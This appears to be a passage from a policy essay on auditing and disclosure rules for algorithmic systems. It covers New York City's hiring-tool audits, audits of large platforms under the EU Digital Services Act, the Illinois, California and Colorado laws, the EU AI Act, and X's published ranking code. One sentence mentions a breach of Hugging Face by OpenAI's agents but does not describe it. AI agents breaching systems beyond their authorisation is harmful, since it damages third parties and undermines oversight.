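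### Which stages the law reaches

The audits required by Local Law 144 mainly cover the output stage. When a tool selects candidates, the audit also covers part of the outcome stage, because the selection rate counts the people who moved forward. When a tool scores candidates instead, the audit only has to compare how often each group scores above the median, and the employer does not have to report or justify its cut-off.

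The law addresses the input stage only through the notices. An applicant can learn which characteristics the résumé tool assesses and, on written request, what type of data it collects and from where. Nobody has to tell the applicant that the developer trained the tool to imitate past hiring. The law places no duties on developers, and Wright and colleagues note that employers and their auditors typically can't see a vendor's training data.

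Yearly audits could give some evidence about the impact stage by showing whether a group's results improve or worsen over time. But DCWP keeps no central collection of audits, and Gerchick and colleagues found that companies often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. Of the 25 reports they found from 2023, only 13 had a counterpart from 2024. Even a complete series would not show whom the company hired, because the audits measure only the tool's results.

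Enforcement is also divided between two agencies. DCWP can penalise an employer for failing to publish an audit, but the Commission on Human Rights enforces the city's anti-discrimination law, and nobody has to send the commission the audit results.

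## What do audits of a company's own safeguards establish?

New York City's audits measure what a hiring tool produces, but not how its developer or the employer manages it. A safeguards audit examines that management by checking the company's conduct against duties set by law or its own policy.

### How a safeguards audit works

Suppose the résumé developer has a written policy that before it releases a new version of the tool, staff must compare the scores of different groups and the head of product must approve the results. An auditor would turn this into criteria, such as a dated test report and a signed approval for each release. The auditor would then ask for these documents from a sample of releases, and might interview the head of product or repeat one of the tests. The auditor would then give an opinion on whether the developer followed its policy.

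An auditor who checks only a sample of releases can miss a breach. If the developer released 12 versions last year and skipped a required test for one of them, an auditor who checks four at random has a one-in-three chance of picking that version.

The policy can also have gaps. This one sets no limit on the difference between groups, so the head of product could approve a version with an impact ratio of 0.60 without violating it. It also doesn't require anyone to justify using past hiring as the training target.

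A safeguards audit can find evidence that an output audit can't. For example, a missing approval shows that a particular person at a particular company didn't do something they were required to do, and the developer can't blame the employer for it.

### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

Most of the evidence on these audits comes from the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. These services use AI to recommend posts, target advertisements and find content to remove.

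Each year the companies must assess the risks their services create. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) lists four categories: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, public debate and public security; and harm involving gender-based violence, public health or personal well-being. The companies must examine how their algorithms, moderation, advertising and use of data affect these risks, then take measures to reduce them.

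An independent auditor checks whether the company met these and its other duties under the DSA. As Zornetta (2026) explains in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, the company commissions and pays for the audit and must give the auditor access to its data and premises. The auditor must be free of conflicts of interest, and the law limits how long an auditor can work for the same platform.

Under the law, as reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), the auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The company publishes the audit report and its own response, called an audit implementation report. The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against these companies, also receives the audit.

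Article 40 of the DSA separately allows outside researchers who pass a vetting process to get data from the platforms to study these risks. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) contrasts this outsider-led route with the yearly audit. Researchers can choose their own questions, and their results can contradict a company's account of its system. In one study of TikTok, accounts that had never posted a comment received the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos they saw. An auditor who checked only that TikTok provided explanations would have missed that these were false.

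### What the auditors checked

The first 19 audit reports came out in late 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, wrote 17 of them.

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, looked for the criteria behind the audit opinions and found very few. EY's criteria for Facebook were the text of the law and the company's own definitions of terms, where it had any. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, excluded opinions on legal interpretation. Similarly, in the management statement in its second-round report, Google (2025) takes responsibility for interpreting the law and developing the benchmarks used to apply it.

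A company's own definitions can decide the result of an audit. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook sets the threshold at seven violations in a year, which lead to a 24-hour block. EY could check whether Facebook applied that rule, but Holznagel found no case in which EY called one of Meta's definitions inadequate. But the audit did make the number public, so others could criticise it.

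The testing was often thin too. To check that Facebook acknowledges reports of illegal content, EY described inspecting "a submission" and confirming that a receipt went out. Facebook and Instagram must also offer a setting for recommendations that don't rely on profiling. Campaign groups had complained that this setting didn't stay on, but EY did not raise this as a problem. In its YouTube report, EY said it gave no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithmic systems. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contained similar statements.

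Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared four first-round reports on three duties that involve AI.

| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options existed and were easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
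| Show minors no ads based on profiling | Said the system sorted minors from adults with reasonable accuracy, but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users had stated | Gave no opinion on the broader duty to protect minors, and did not examine how TikTok determines age |
| Target no ads using sensitive data, such as health or religion | Checked that advertisers could not select such categories | Noted that contracts made others responsible for the data in ad campaigns | Tested whether the system blocked banned keywords |

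None of the advertising checks could rule out that a system had inferred someone's religion or health from other behaviour and used that instead.

Solarova and colleagues also noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditor, KPMG, admitted the limits of its evidence, while the other platforms passed despite similar difficulties. A better grade might therefore reflect a less candid auditor, or KPMG might have demanded more proof. The published reports aren't enough to tell, because the researchers couldn't see the confidential annexes or check whether the auditors had done what they described.

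The researchers attribute part of the problem to ISAE 3000, the international assurance standard the auditors used. It came out of financial auditing, and its methods include inspecting documents, watching a procedure, interviewing staff and repeating a check. These methods work well for a control that stays the same until somebody changes it, but a recommender system that keeps learning from new data may behave differently a week after the audit.

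Auditors can disagree about what a duty requires and still give the same grade. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms on a duty concerning influencers' disclosure of paid promotion. All eight passed, although their auditors had interpreted the duty differently and tested it with varying rigour.

Auditors do not approve everything. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026), an article by KPMG staff, reports that 19 of the 21 platforms that had published second-round audit reports received negative opinions. Only Stripchat received a fully positive one. KPMG (2026) also reports that the share of negative opinions fell from 11% to 6% between the rounds, while the share of positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. Both sets of figures can be right, because a platform may fail a few duties and pass dozens.

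KPMG, which sells these audits, describes the change as a steady improvement. Platforms may have become more compliant, but at least one had also replaced a critical auditor.

### The auditor that X replaced

In December 2023, the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had broken several DSA duties, including those on assessing and reducing risks. It also opened similar investigations into AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors of those four declined to give an opinion on the risk duties, arguing that the Commission might have evidence they hadn't seen. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO had recommended this approach. Holznagel finds no basis for it in the DSA and points out that it leaves the areas where scrutiny matters most unaudited.

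*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that only FTI Consulting, X's first auditor, had given negative opinions on the risk duties. According to FTI, X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X said it had assessed the risks from data separately, but didn't produce that assessment. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for treating this policy only as a protection and not considering whether it might also create risks.

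X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties, saying that the law was unclear and that the Commission might eventually disagree with FTI. It hired BDO for the second round, and BDO gave no opinion on the duties under investigation.

A year after FTI described specific failures, BDO's new audit contained no conclusion about them. BDO belonged to the industry group, so X could expect it to withhold its opinion. There is no proof that X chose BDO to avoid criticism. X was free to change auditors, and some other EU audit rules require companies to do so periodically.

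### What enforcement has followed

Albert writes that the Commission bases its enforcement decisions on its own findings, with audits as background. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency duties and continued investigating whether X had met its risk duties. According to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026), TikTok came under pressure in November 2026 to change its For You feed, the main stream of recommended videos.

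A case against Meta shows most clearly what the audits left out. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026), the European Commission said that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had produced billions of views in the EU. Many of the advertisements used AI-generated or altered images of public figures to promote false investments. The Commission preliminarily found that Meta did not properly assess this risk or take effective measures against it. It said the risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four yearly risk assessments.

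EY had given no opinion on these risk duties in its first Facebook audit, because the Commission was already investigating. So EY neither cleared Meta nor warned anyone about the scams in that audit. Meta can still contest the findings. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

### The Illinois and California laws

In 2026 two US states passed laws on audits of AI companies. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July, requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

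From January 2028, each company must publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk that its model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The framework must describe the company's approach to managing this risk, including testing for dangerous capabilities, deciding whether to release a model, and preventing its theft. Under the Act, the company chooses its own thresholds and protections.

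Each year, an independent auditor must check whether the company complied with these duties, including its duty to follow its own framework. The auditor's report must describe any major departures and the reasons for them. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the company has appointed senior staff with real authority to run them. That assessment could help a regulator find out who was in charge of a safeguard that failed.

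The auditor can see unredacted material, but the company can restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and information that might endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must generally explain what kind of material it removed and why. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can ask for access to the report, but the company can make the same redactions for them.

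A company that doesn't follow its own framework or skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the Act, so people who suffer harm can sue only under other laws.

California enacted two laws on 9 September 2026, with their main duties due in 2028 and 2029. They regulate auditors but don't require any company to hire one. The first, SB 813, creates a category of "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems (text and history in CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for choosing these organizations and procedures for removing them. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but doesn't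 decide the case. An early draft would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care.

The other law, AB 1405, requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From then on, only registered auditors can sell audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor must tell the client what it found, how to fix any deficiencies, whether the client followed its own safety rules, and what the audit couldn't cover. The auditor must also keep its supporting documents for ten years.

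| | Illinois Act | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | The largest frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | Nobody | Nobody |
| What the auditor examines | Whether the developer met the Act's duties and followed its own framework | The risks of an AI system | Internal controls needed to comply with state law |
| What becomes public | A summary and a redacted report | The state's criteria for verification organisations | Details of each auditor, but not its reports on clients |
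| Sanction in the law | A penalty for the developer | Loss of the organisation's official status | Removal of the auditor from the registry |

### Can a company pass while harm continues?

A company that writes the standard and pays the auditor may pass its audit while people continue to suffer harm. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu call this "audit-washing".

The European evidence supports the complaint about standards more than the complaint about money, since auditors gave many negative opinions to clients who were paying them. They were least demanding about broad duties, such as assessing risks to public debate, where a company had the most freedom to decide what compliance meant. The same could happen in Illinois. A developer that sets weak requirements in its framework and meets them has complied with that part of the Act, although publication lets outsiders see how weak the requirements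 are.

A company still has some influence over the auditors it chooses and pays. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* notes that many of the large accounting firms already had relationships with the platforms they audited. An investigator can also rely on free services from the company it investigates. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR used about $400,000 worth of services that OpenAI provided for free.

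One reply is to regulate auditors the way states regulate accountants. Under AB 1405, auditors can't have interests that would compromise their independence or review systems they helped to build. They also can't assign someone to audit a company where that person had a relevant job in the past year. Earlier drafts would have stopped auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law only bans them from seeking or accepting a job with the client during the audit. The Illinois Act forbids any financial interest between the auditor and the developer, except a fee that doesn't depend on the result. Under both laws, the company still picks its auditor.

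Rules for auditors can help expose misconduct but don't always prevent it, as a case from financial auditing shows. Albert reports that in 2025 the UK regulator fined BDO £6.5 million for faking audit evidence, in a case unrelated to X. A regulator with the power to inspect auditors' work caught and punished the misconduct, which a registry of names and qualifications could not do by itself. But the faking went on for several years, even though financial auditing is a mature profession with detailed rules. One case can't show how common such faking is.

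AB 1405 relies heavily on the accounting profession. Licensed accountants satisfy its rules on independence and reporting if they follow their own professional standards, and California's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. This avoids duplicate rules, but accounting firms also conducted most of the DSA audits, and their professional methods did not cover how to judge a recommender system.

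Common standards for the systems themselves would address that weakness more directly. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of SB 813 would have required a state commission to publish standards for assessing AI systems. Under the final law, the agency must consider existing standards when it chooses verification organisations, and each applicant proposes its own tests and measures. Solarova and colleagues warn, however, that uniform methods could be too rigid to suit very different platforms or keep up with changes in their algorithms.

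Making auditors liable for careless opinions would give them a reason to audit more carefully. None of the three US laws gives injured people a right to sue an auditor. But liability could also lead auditors to withhold opinions. Albert thinks fear of it was an unstated reason why the DSA auditors did so during investigations. An auditor who can be sued for a wrong opinion, but not for refusing to give one, has a reason to refuse. Liability would work better alongside a rule on when auditors must reach a conclusion.

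Companies also object that different rules in each state add cost without adding safety. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws. Illinois was the third state to regulate the largest developers, after California and New York, and the first to require independent audits. However, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), considers the three states' laws similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models everywhere.

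The laws already avoid some duplication. Illinois can let a developer comply by following an equivalent federal rule, if that rule also requires independent audits. SB 813 directs California's agency to accept audits done for other purposes if they meet its requirements. So the objection is a good reason to let one audit serve several states, but a weak reason not to require audits. A single law wouldn't guarantee consistency either. The DSA applies across the EU, yet its auditors disagreed about what the same duties meant.

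### From a missed procedure to a harmed person

Suppose an auditor finds that the résumé developer skipped the group comparison for version 7 of its tool. This finding traces a failure at the output stage to a named company, which released the tool without checking its scores. If the policy made the head of product responsible for approval, the finding also identifies who should explain the failure.

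An auditor can conclude that the developer broke its policy by not running a test on version 7, but this doesn't show that the failure caused anyone to be rejected for a job. To show that, a rejected applicant would need to know whether version 7 had scored her résumé, whether the missing test would have revealed a penalty for career gaps, and whether the developer would then have changed the tool. The audit also wouldn't cover the employer, which rejected her because her score fell below its cut-off.

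The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to assess their effects on elections, public health and other matters, so auditors are supposed to look beyond a company's safeguards. In practice, most auditors checked that a company had a process for assessing these effects but did not determine whether its conclusions were right.

The Commission's case against Meta comes closer to connecting a failure with a harm. The Commission cites specific weaknesses, such as poor detection of fake accounts that post scam advertisements in bulk, and the advertisements that reached users. But a user who lost money would still have to show which advertisement led to the loss and that better safeguards would have stopped it.

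## What do disclosure duties reveal, and to whom?

Disclosure duties can inform those who would never commission an audit, such as a company choosing software or an applicant who has just been rejected. What they can do with the information varies a great deal.

A business customer can use disclosed information to decide whether to buy a system and how to set it up. The employer in the résumé example could keep its cut-off at 60 because the developer's manual advises it. An affected person can check a decision for mistakes, ask the employer to reconsider or bring a claim, but usually sees only their own case. The public, in practice mostly journalists, researchers and campaigners, can compare many systems and look for patterns, but generally can't make a company answer questions. Regulators often can, so some duties require disclosure to them instead.

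### What the EU AI Act requires companies to disclose

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists software that sorts CVs for recruitment among these systems, so the résumé tool would be high-risk.

The developer of a high-risk system must give deployers instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to take measures to follow these instructions. A regulator could therefore judge the employer against the résumé developer's warning about cut-offs above 60, and the employer would have to explain why it chose 75. The same rule gives developers a reason to fill their instructions with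 warnings so that they can blame customers later.

The employer must also tell applicants when it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. The Act's recitals, which explain its aims and are reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, say this notice should describe the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation. Article 26 doesn't require the notice to give the applicant's score, the cut-off or the developer's name. Employers must separately inform workers' representatives before using a high-risk system at work. RTR's *Deployer obligations*, guidance from an Austrian regulator, lists tools that filter job applications among these systems.

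Before they first use an AI system, public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance must assess its effects on fundamental rights. They have to describe who could suffer harm, how people will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, then send the results to the authority that supervises AI systems on the market. An ordinary private employer is exempt, so the employer in the example wouldn't have to consider in such an assessment whom a cut-off of 75 might exclude.

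The public's main source of information will be an EU database in which developers register high-risk systems. Entries must include the instructions for use, except in law enforcement and migration. A rejected applicant could therefore read the developer's warning about the cut-off, but would still need to find out which cut-off the employer had used. Public authorities must also register their own use of these systems.

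Developers of some systems on the high-risk list can decide that their product is exempt because it poses no significant risk. They must still register the system, and the original Act also required them to publish a short summary of their reasons. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), removed the summary requirement. The public will see which exemption a company claims but not why. Developers must still document their assessment, and national authorities can ask for it. The regulation's recitals justify the change by saying that these systems don't pose a significant risk, but the summary would have let outsiders check that claim.

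A separate set of labelling duties applies to AI systems whatever their risk classification, according to a note by the law firm Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Developers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and must mark generated content so that software can detect it. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, the use of emotion recognition and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. If the employer used a chatbot to interview applicants, these duties would require that the applicants know it was a chatbot, but not that they know how it assessed their answers.

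*Article 86* of the EU AI Act lets people ask the deployer to explain a decision that significantly affects them. The explanation must cover the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, according to the unofficial copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

### When the duties begin

Regulation 2026/1744, often called the AI Omnibus, postponed many of these duties. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the European Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council decided on 29 June, and their presidents signed the regulation on 8 July. It took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started. The recitals cite late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the postponement.

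| Duty | Who tells whom | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Identify AI interactions, deepfakes and certain AI-written text | Developers and deployers tell users and audiences | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark generated content | Developers tell anyone who checks the content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Give instructions for use | Developer tells deployer | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
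| Notify people about decisions made with listed high-risk systems | Deployer tells affected people | 2 December 2027 |
| Assess effects on fundamental rights | Certain deployers tell the authority | 2 December 2027 |
| Explain an individual decision | Deployer tells an affected person who asks | 2 August 2026, but see below |

The right to an explanation under Article 86 applies from August 2026, because the Omnibus didn't postpone it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether a rejected applicant can demand an explanation between those dates. Registration has the same problem, because it wasn't postponed either.

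Older systems may remain exempt for much longer. The Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market in December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. According to the recitals, a developer can keep selling new copies of the same model under this exemption. If the résumé developer releases its tool in November 2027 and leaves the design alone, a private employer could buy it in 2031 and neither would owe the high-risk disclosures. Developers of systems intended for public authorities, and the authorities using them, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. For commercial software that changes every few months, coverage will depend largely on which updates count as significant.

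### What a person refused credit can learn

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice explained what this right requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated CK as not creditworthy enough. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't given CK the required information, but the City of Vienna declined to enforce that finding. CK challenged the city's decision, and the Vienna court hearing the challenge asked the Court of Justice what the company had to disclose.

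The Court held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and in a form the person can understand. Sending the algorithm, or a description of every step in the calculation, isn't enough. The Court suggested that a company might instead tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. It said the purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people challenge the decision.

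Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed trade secret protection. Under the ruling, a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person affected may see. National law can't automatically bar access when a trade secret is involved. The ruling also placed the duty to explain on the company that produced the score, although another company had refused the contract.

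This kind of explanation would only partly help a rejected job applicant. Suppose the employer's cut-off is 75 and an applicant with a career gap scores 68. The employer tells her that she would have scored 79 without the gap. She knows that the gap lowered her score by 11 points, and she can ask what it has to do with the job. But even with the gap, she would have passed at the developer's recommended cut-off of 60. An explanation that varies only her personal data draws attention to her career history and leaves out the employer's choice to raise the cut-off.

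The GDPR right is also limited to decisions based solely on automated processing, although the Court of Justice has treated a credit score itself as such a decision when a lender relies heavily on it. If a recruiter reads each application and gives real weight to other evidence, the right may not apply. Article 86 of the AI Act doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could fill part of this gap. Its reference to the "main elements" of a decision might also cover the cut-off, but no court has yet interpreted the phrase.

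### What public registers leave out

Canada's federal government published its first register of AI systems in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies. It counted features such as each system's main users, status and supplier, then coded the descriptions using a framework for studying public-sector algorithms. The framework focuses on the discretion of staff, administrative matters such as training and resources, and the algorithm's data and uncertainty. The study also looked for what the entries regularly omitted.

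Das and colleagues found that departments used 86% of the systems internally, to make their work more efficient. The entries described the technology and its capabilities but said little about the judgement staff exercise when they use it, the training they need or how they deal with uncertain results. They conclude that the register presents AI as reliable equipment rather than as part of decisions people might want to contest, and describe the result as "visibility without contestability".

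For a harmed person, these omissions matter most at the outcome stage. An entry might describe a tool that flags applications for review and name its supplier, but omit how much freedom an official has to disregard the flag. The person then can't tell whether to question the official, the department or the supplier. The omissions matter less for a tool that transcribes meetings, and many internal tools may be equally harmless. The researchers studied the register rather than the systems or the offices that use them, so their findings don't show that the departments lack this information. Canada separately requires agencies to complete an impact assessment for automated decision systems. The coding also relied on the researchers' judgement, and they didn't calculate how consistently different coders would have applied it.

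A register is also only as complete as the reports agencies send in. In August 2026 the New York State Comptroller published a follow-up to a 2023 audit of how New York City's agencies govern their own AI (separate from the Comptroller's review of the hiring law). According to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools, no consistent citywide standards and no formal process for the public to raise concerns. It relied on agencies to report their own tools, and some risk assessments were voluntary.

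The city's technology office replied that its March 2026 report listed a record number of algorithmic tools. That reflects more reporting, but the count doesn't reveal how many tools are missing. A resident who suspects that an unlisted tool affected a decision can't use the list to find out, and had no formal process for raising the concern with the city. The city council has ordered a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, due by June 2026, to assess agencies' tools and create a complaints process. City Hall told City & State that the budget funds six positions, but had announced nothing further about the office's work.

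### Where the trail ends in X's code

Publishing a system's source code might avoid the problem of vague descriptions. Twitter (now X) released much of the code behind its recommendations in 2023 and published a major update in 2025. The company said the first release would let outsiders work out "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) tested how far the 2025 release allows this.

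The code X released runs to roughly 615,000 lines, so the researchers worked backwards from the finished For You timeline. For each step that affects what users see, they traced the data and calculations behind it until they found the source in the release or reached something X hadn't published. They also checked that the current system could still reach each piece of code, because the release contained leftovers from older versions. They sorted their findings into four levels and recorded 13 "dead-ends", where working code depends on something missing from the release.

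| What outsiders can see | Example | Dead-ends |
|---|---|---|
| The rule and its values | The system drops posts more than 48 hours old before ranking | 0 |
| The rule, but not the values X uses | The weights X gives to likes, replies and other reactions | 3 |
| A request to another service and what comes back | The model that predicts how a user will react to a post | 6 |
| Only a name | The table of "evergreen" posts that get extra chances to appear | 4 |

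The ranking step shows how much the missing parts matter. A model predicts the probability of 15 kinds of reaction to each post, and the system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

Here p₁ might be the chance that the user will like the post, and w₁ the value X places on a like. The release includes neither the model nor the real weights. The published default weights are all zero, so anyone who used them would give every post a base score of zero. Outsiders can see that X rewards some reactions more than others, but not which ones.

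X's treatment of paid accounts shows how a choice can become harder to trace over time. In the 2023 code, if an author had a blue checkmark, which people can buy, X multiplied the post's score by 4 for the author's followers and by 2 for everyone else, and someone had plainly chosen those numbers. In the 2025 code, these boosts are gone or no longer run. Checkmark status instead goes into the prediction model, which may raise or lower a post's score by an amount that the release doesn't show. X has also begun using Grok, its language model, to label posts as spam or low quality, but hasn't published the definitions or the instructions Grok receives. An author who loses readers because of a wrong label can't tell whether the error came from X's definition or from how Grok applied it.

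The leftover code can also mislead readers. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to undefined settings in code that the system no longer runs, including a setting that used to help authors who paid. Without checking for this, they would have criticised X for features it had stopped using.

The study covered one voluntary release, and X chose what to include. A legal duty could require more. The researchers would ask for the real weights, Grok's instructions and a record of which settings are switched on, among other things. Outsiders can't confirm that published code is the code a company runs. Even the real weights wouldn't show who at X chose them or why.

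### Seeing a system and holding someone to account

The media and technology scholars Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford anticipated many of these difficulties in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). They argue that seeing inside a system is not enough to govern it. If the people who see a problem cannot make anyone respond, in their view, disclosure achieves little and may make the public cynical. It can also shift work onto individuals, who must find, understand and act on the information on their own.

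Ananny and Crawford also point out that an organisation can hide important facts by releasing too much, that technical detail can be visible without being understandable, and that a system may have changed by the time anyone examines it. Full openness can also expose vulnerable people to harm. Their more basic objection is to the assumption that looking inside an algorithm explains what it does. The résumé tool's effects come from its training data, the employer's cut-off and the recruiters' habits together, so even complete access to the model would leave much of the cause unexplained. Without arguing for secrecy, they recommend examining all of these, including the institutions and people with the power to change them.

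Defenders of disclosure can accept most of this and still argue that disclosure gives investigators a starting point. The Comptroller's review of the city's hiring law, for example, used lists that researchers had compiled from published audits. CK's request for an explanation led to a ruling that applies across the EU. Regulators and approved researchers can use the gaps in X's code to make specific demands under the Digital Services Act, where previously they could only have asked in general terms how the system works.

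The reply is strongest when someone who receives one piece of information can then get more. CK could go to an authority and then to court, while a reader of Canada's register learns that a system exists but may have nowhere to ask about it. The reply is also weak when organisations disclose nothing, as with the missing hiring audits in New York.

Under the amended AI Act, a rejected applicant could seek further evidence by taking the employer's notice and explanation to a national equality body. If that body needs records for its work, it can request them from the authority that supervises AI systems. The authority must provide access without undue delay and, where necessary, get the records from the developer or the employer. The equality body could then compare the developer's instructions with the employer's cut-off, which the applicant couldn't do herself. But this route depends on the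 supervisory authorities being in place. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reported after the Omnibus passed that several member states had yet to appoint theirs, a year after the deadline.

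## Why do remedies for errors miss many harms?

The applicant who would have passed without her career gap can see what lowered her score, but her options depend largely on whether anyone made a mistake. Many remedies for automated decisions provide error-focused redress, in which a person learns of a decision, shows that the data or the result was wrong, and gets it corrected. This would help her if the tool had misread her employment dates and found a gap that didn't exist. But if the gap is real, the tool read her résumé correctly and there is no error to correct.

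### How Colorado's law works

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a law due to apply from 1 January 2027, sets out these steps in detail. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. This means that a tool's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. New York City's hiring law exempts an employer that gives a tool's score and an applicant's experience equal weight, but Colorado's would generally cover that employer.

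If the résumé employer were hiring in Colorado, it would have to tell applicants about the tool before using it, and could do so with a prominent public notice. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, it would have to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language and explain her rights. She could then ask for the tool's name, version number and developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. She could tell from the version number whether her résumé went through version 7, which the developer released without comparing groups. The employer could withhold trade secrets but would have to tell her it had done so.

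She could also ask the employer to correct inaccurate personal data and to have a person reconsider the decision "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision. They must also look at the underlying evidence and can't just default to the tool's output. But the law does not require anyone to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". Under draft rules from October 2026, the applicant could see her score of 68 but would have no right to have it corrected.

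Human review goes further than correcting errors, because a reviewer could advance her even if all the data were right. But the reviewer reconsiders only her application, and the law does not require the reviewer to ask why the tool penalises career gaps or why the cut-off is 75.

The law also requires courts to divide fault between developer and deployer, according to each one's share, in discrimination cases that people bring under Colorado's existing laws. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed or contracted for. If the employer had kept the recommended cut-off of 60, the developer could be liable for a training target that penalised career gaps. If the employer had raised the cut-off to 75 against the manual's advice, the developer could argue that it never intended this use. The law generally voids contract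 terms that make one company cover liability for the other's discrimination. These rules suit both versions of the example, but somebody has to bring a case and find out which one happened.

Only the attorney general can enforce the duties on notice, correction and review. Before going to court, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation, unless it can't be fixed or was knowing or repeated. This grace period ends in 2030. The law gives individuals no new right to sue, but it leaves their existing rights in place. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post.

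### What Colorado dropped, and who objects

The new law replaces one from 2024 that had yet to take effect. According to Byte Back (2026), a legal blog, the 2024 law was the first comprehensive state AI law in the US to impose a duty of reasonable care on developers and deployers of high-risk systems. Scace (2026) notes in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that it also required companies using AI to take steps against algorithmic discrimination. Businesses had criticised its requirements for risk management and impact assessments, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

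Those duties would have applied before anyone was rejected, when the developer could still change its training target and the employer could still change its cut-off. Under the new law, the developer must tell the employer what categories of data it used to train the tool, and describe the tool's known limitations and harmful uses. But the law no longer requires either company to look for discrimination in advance, and most of an applicant's rights begin only after a bad outcome.

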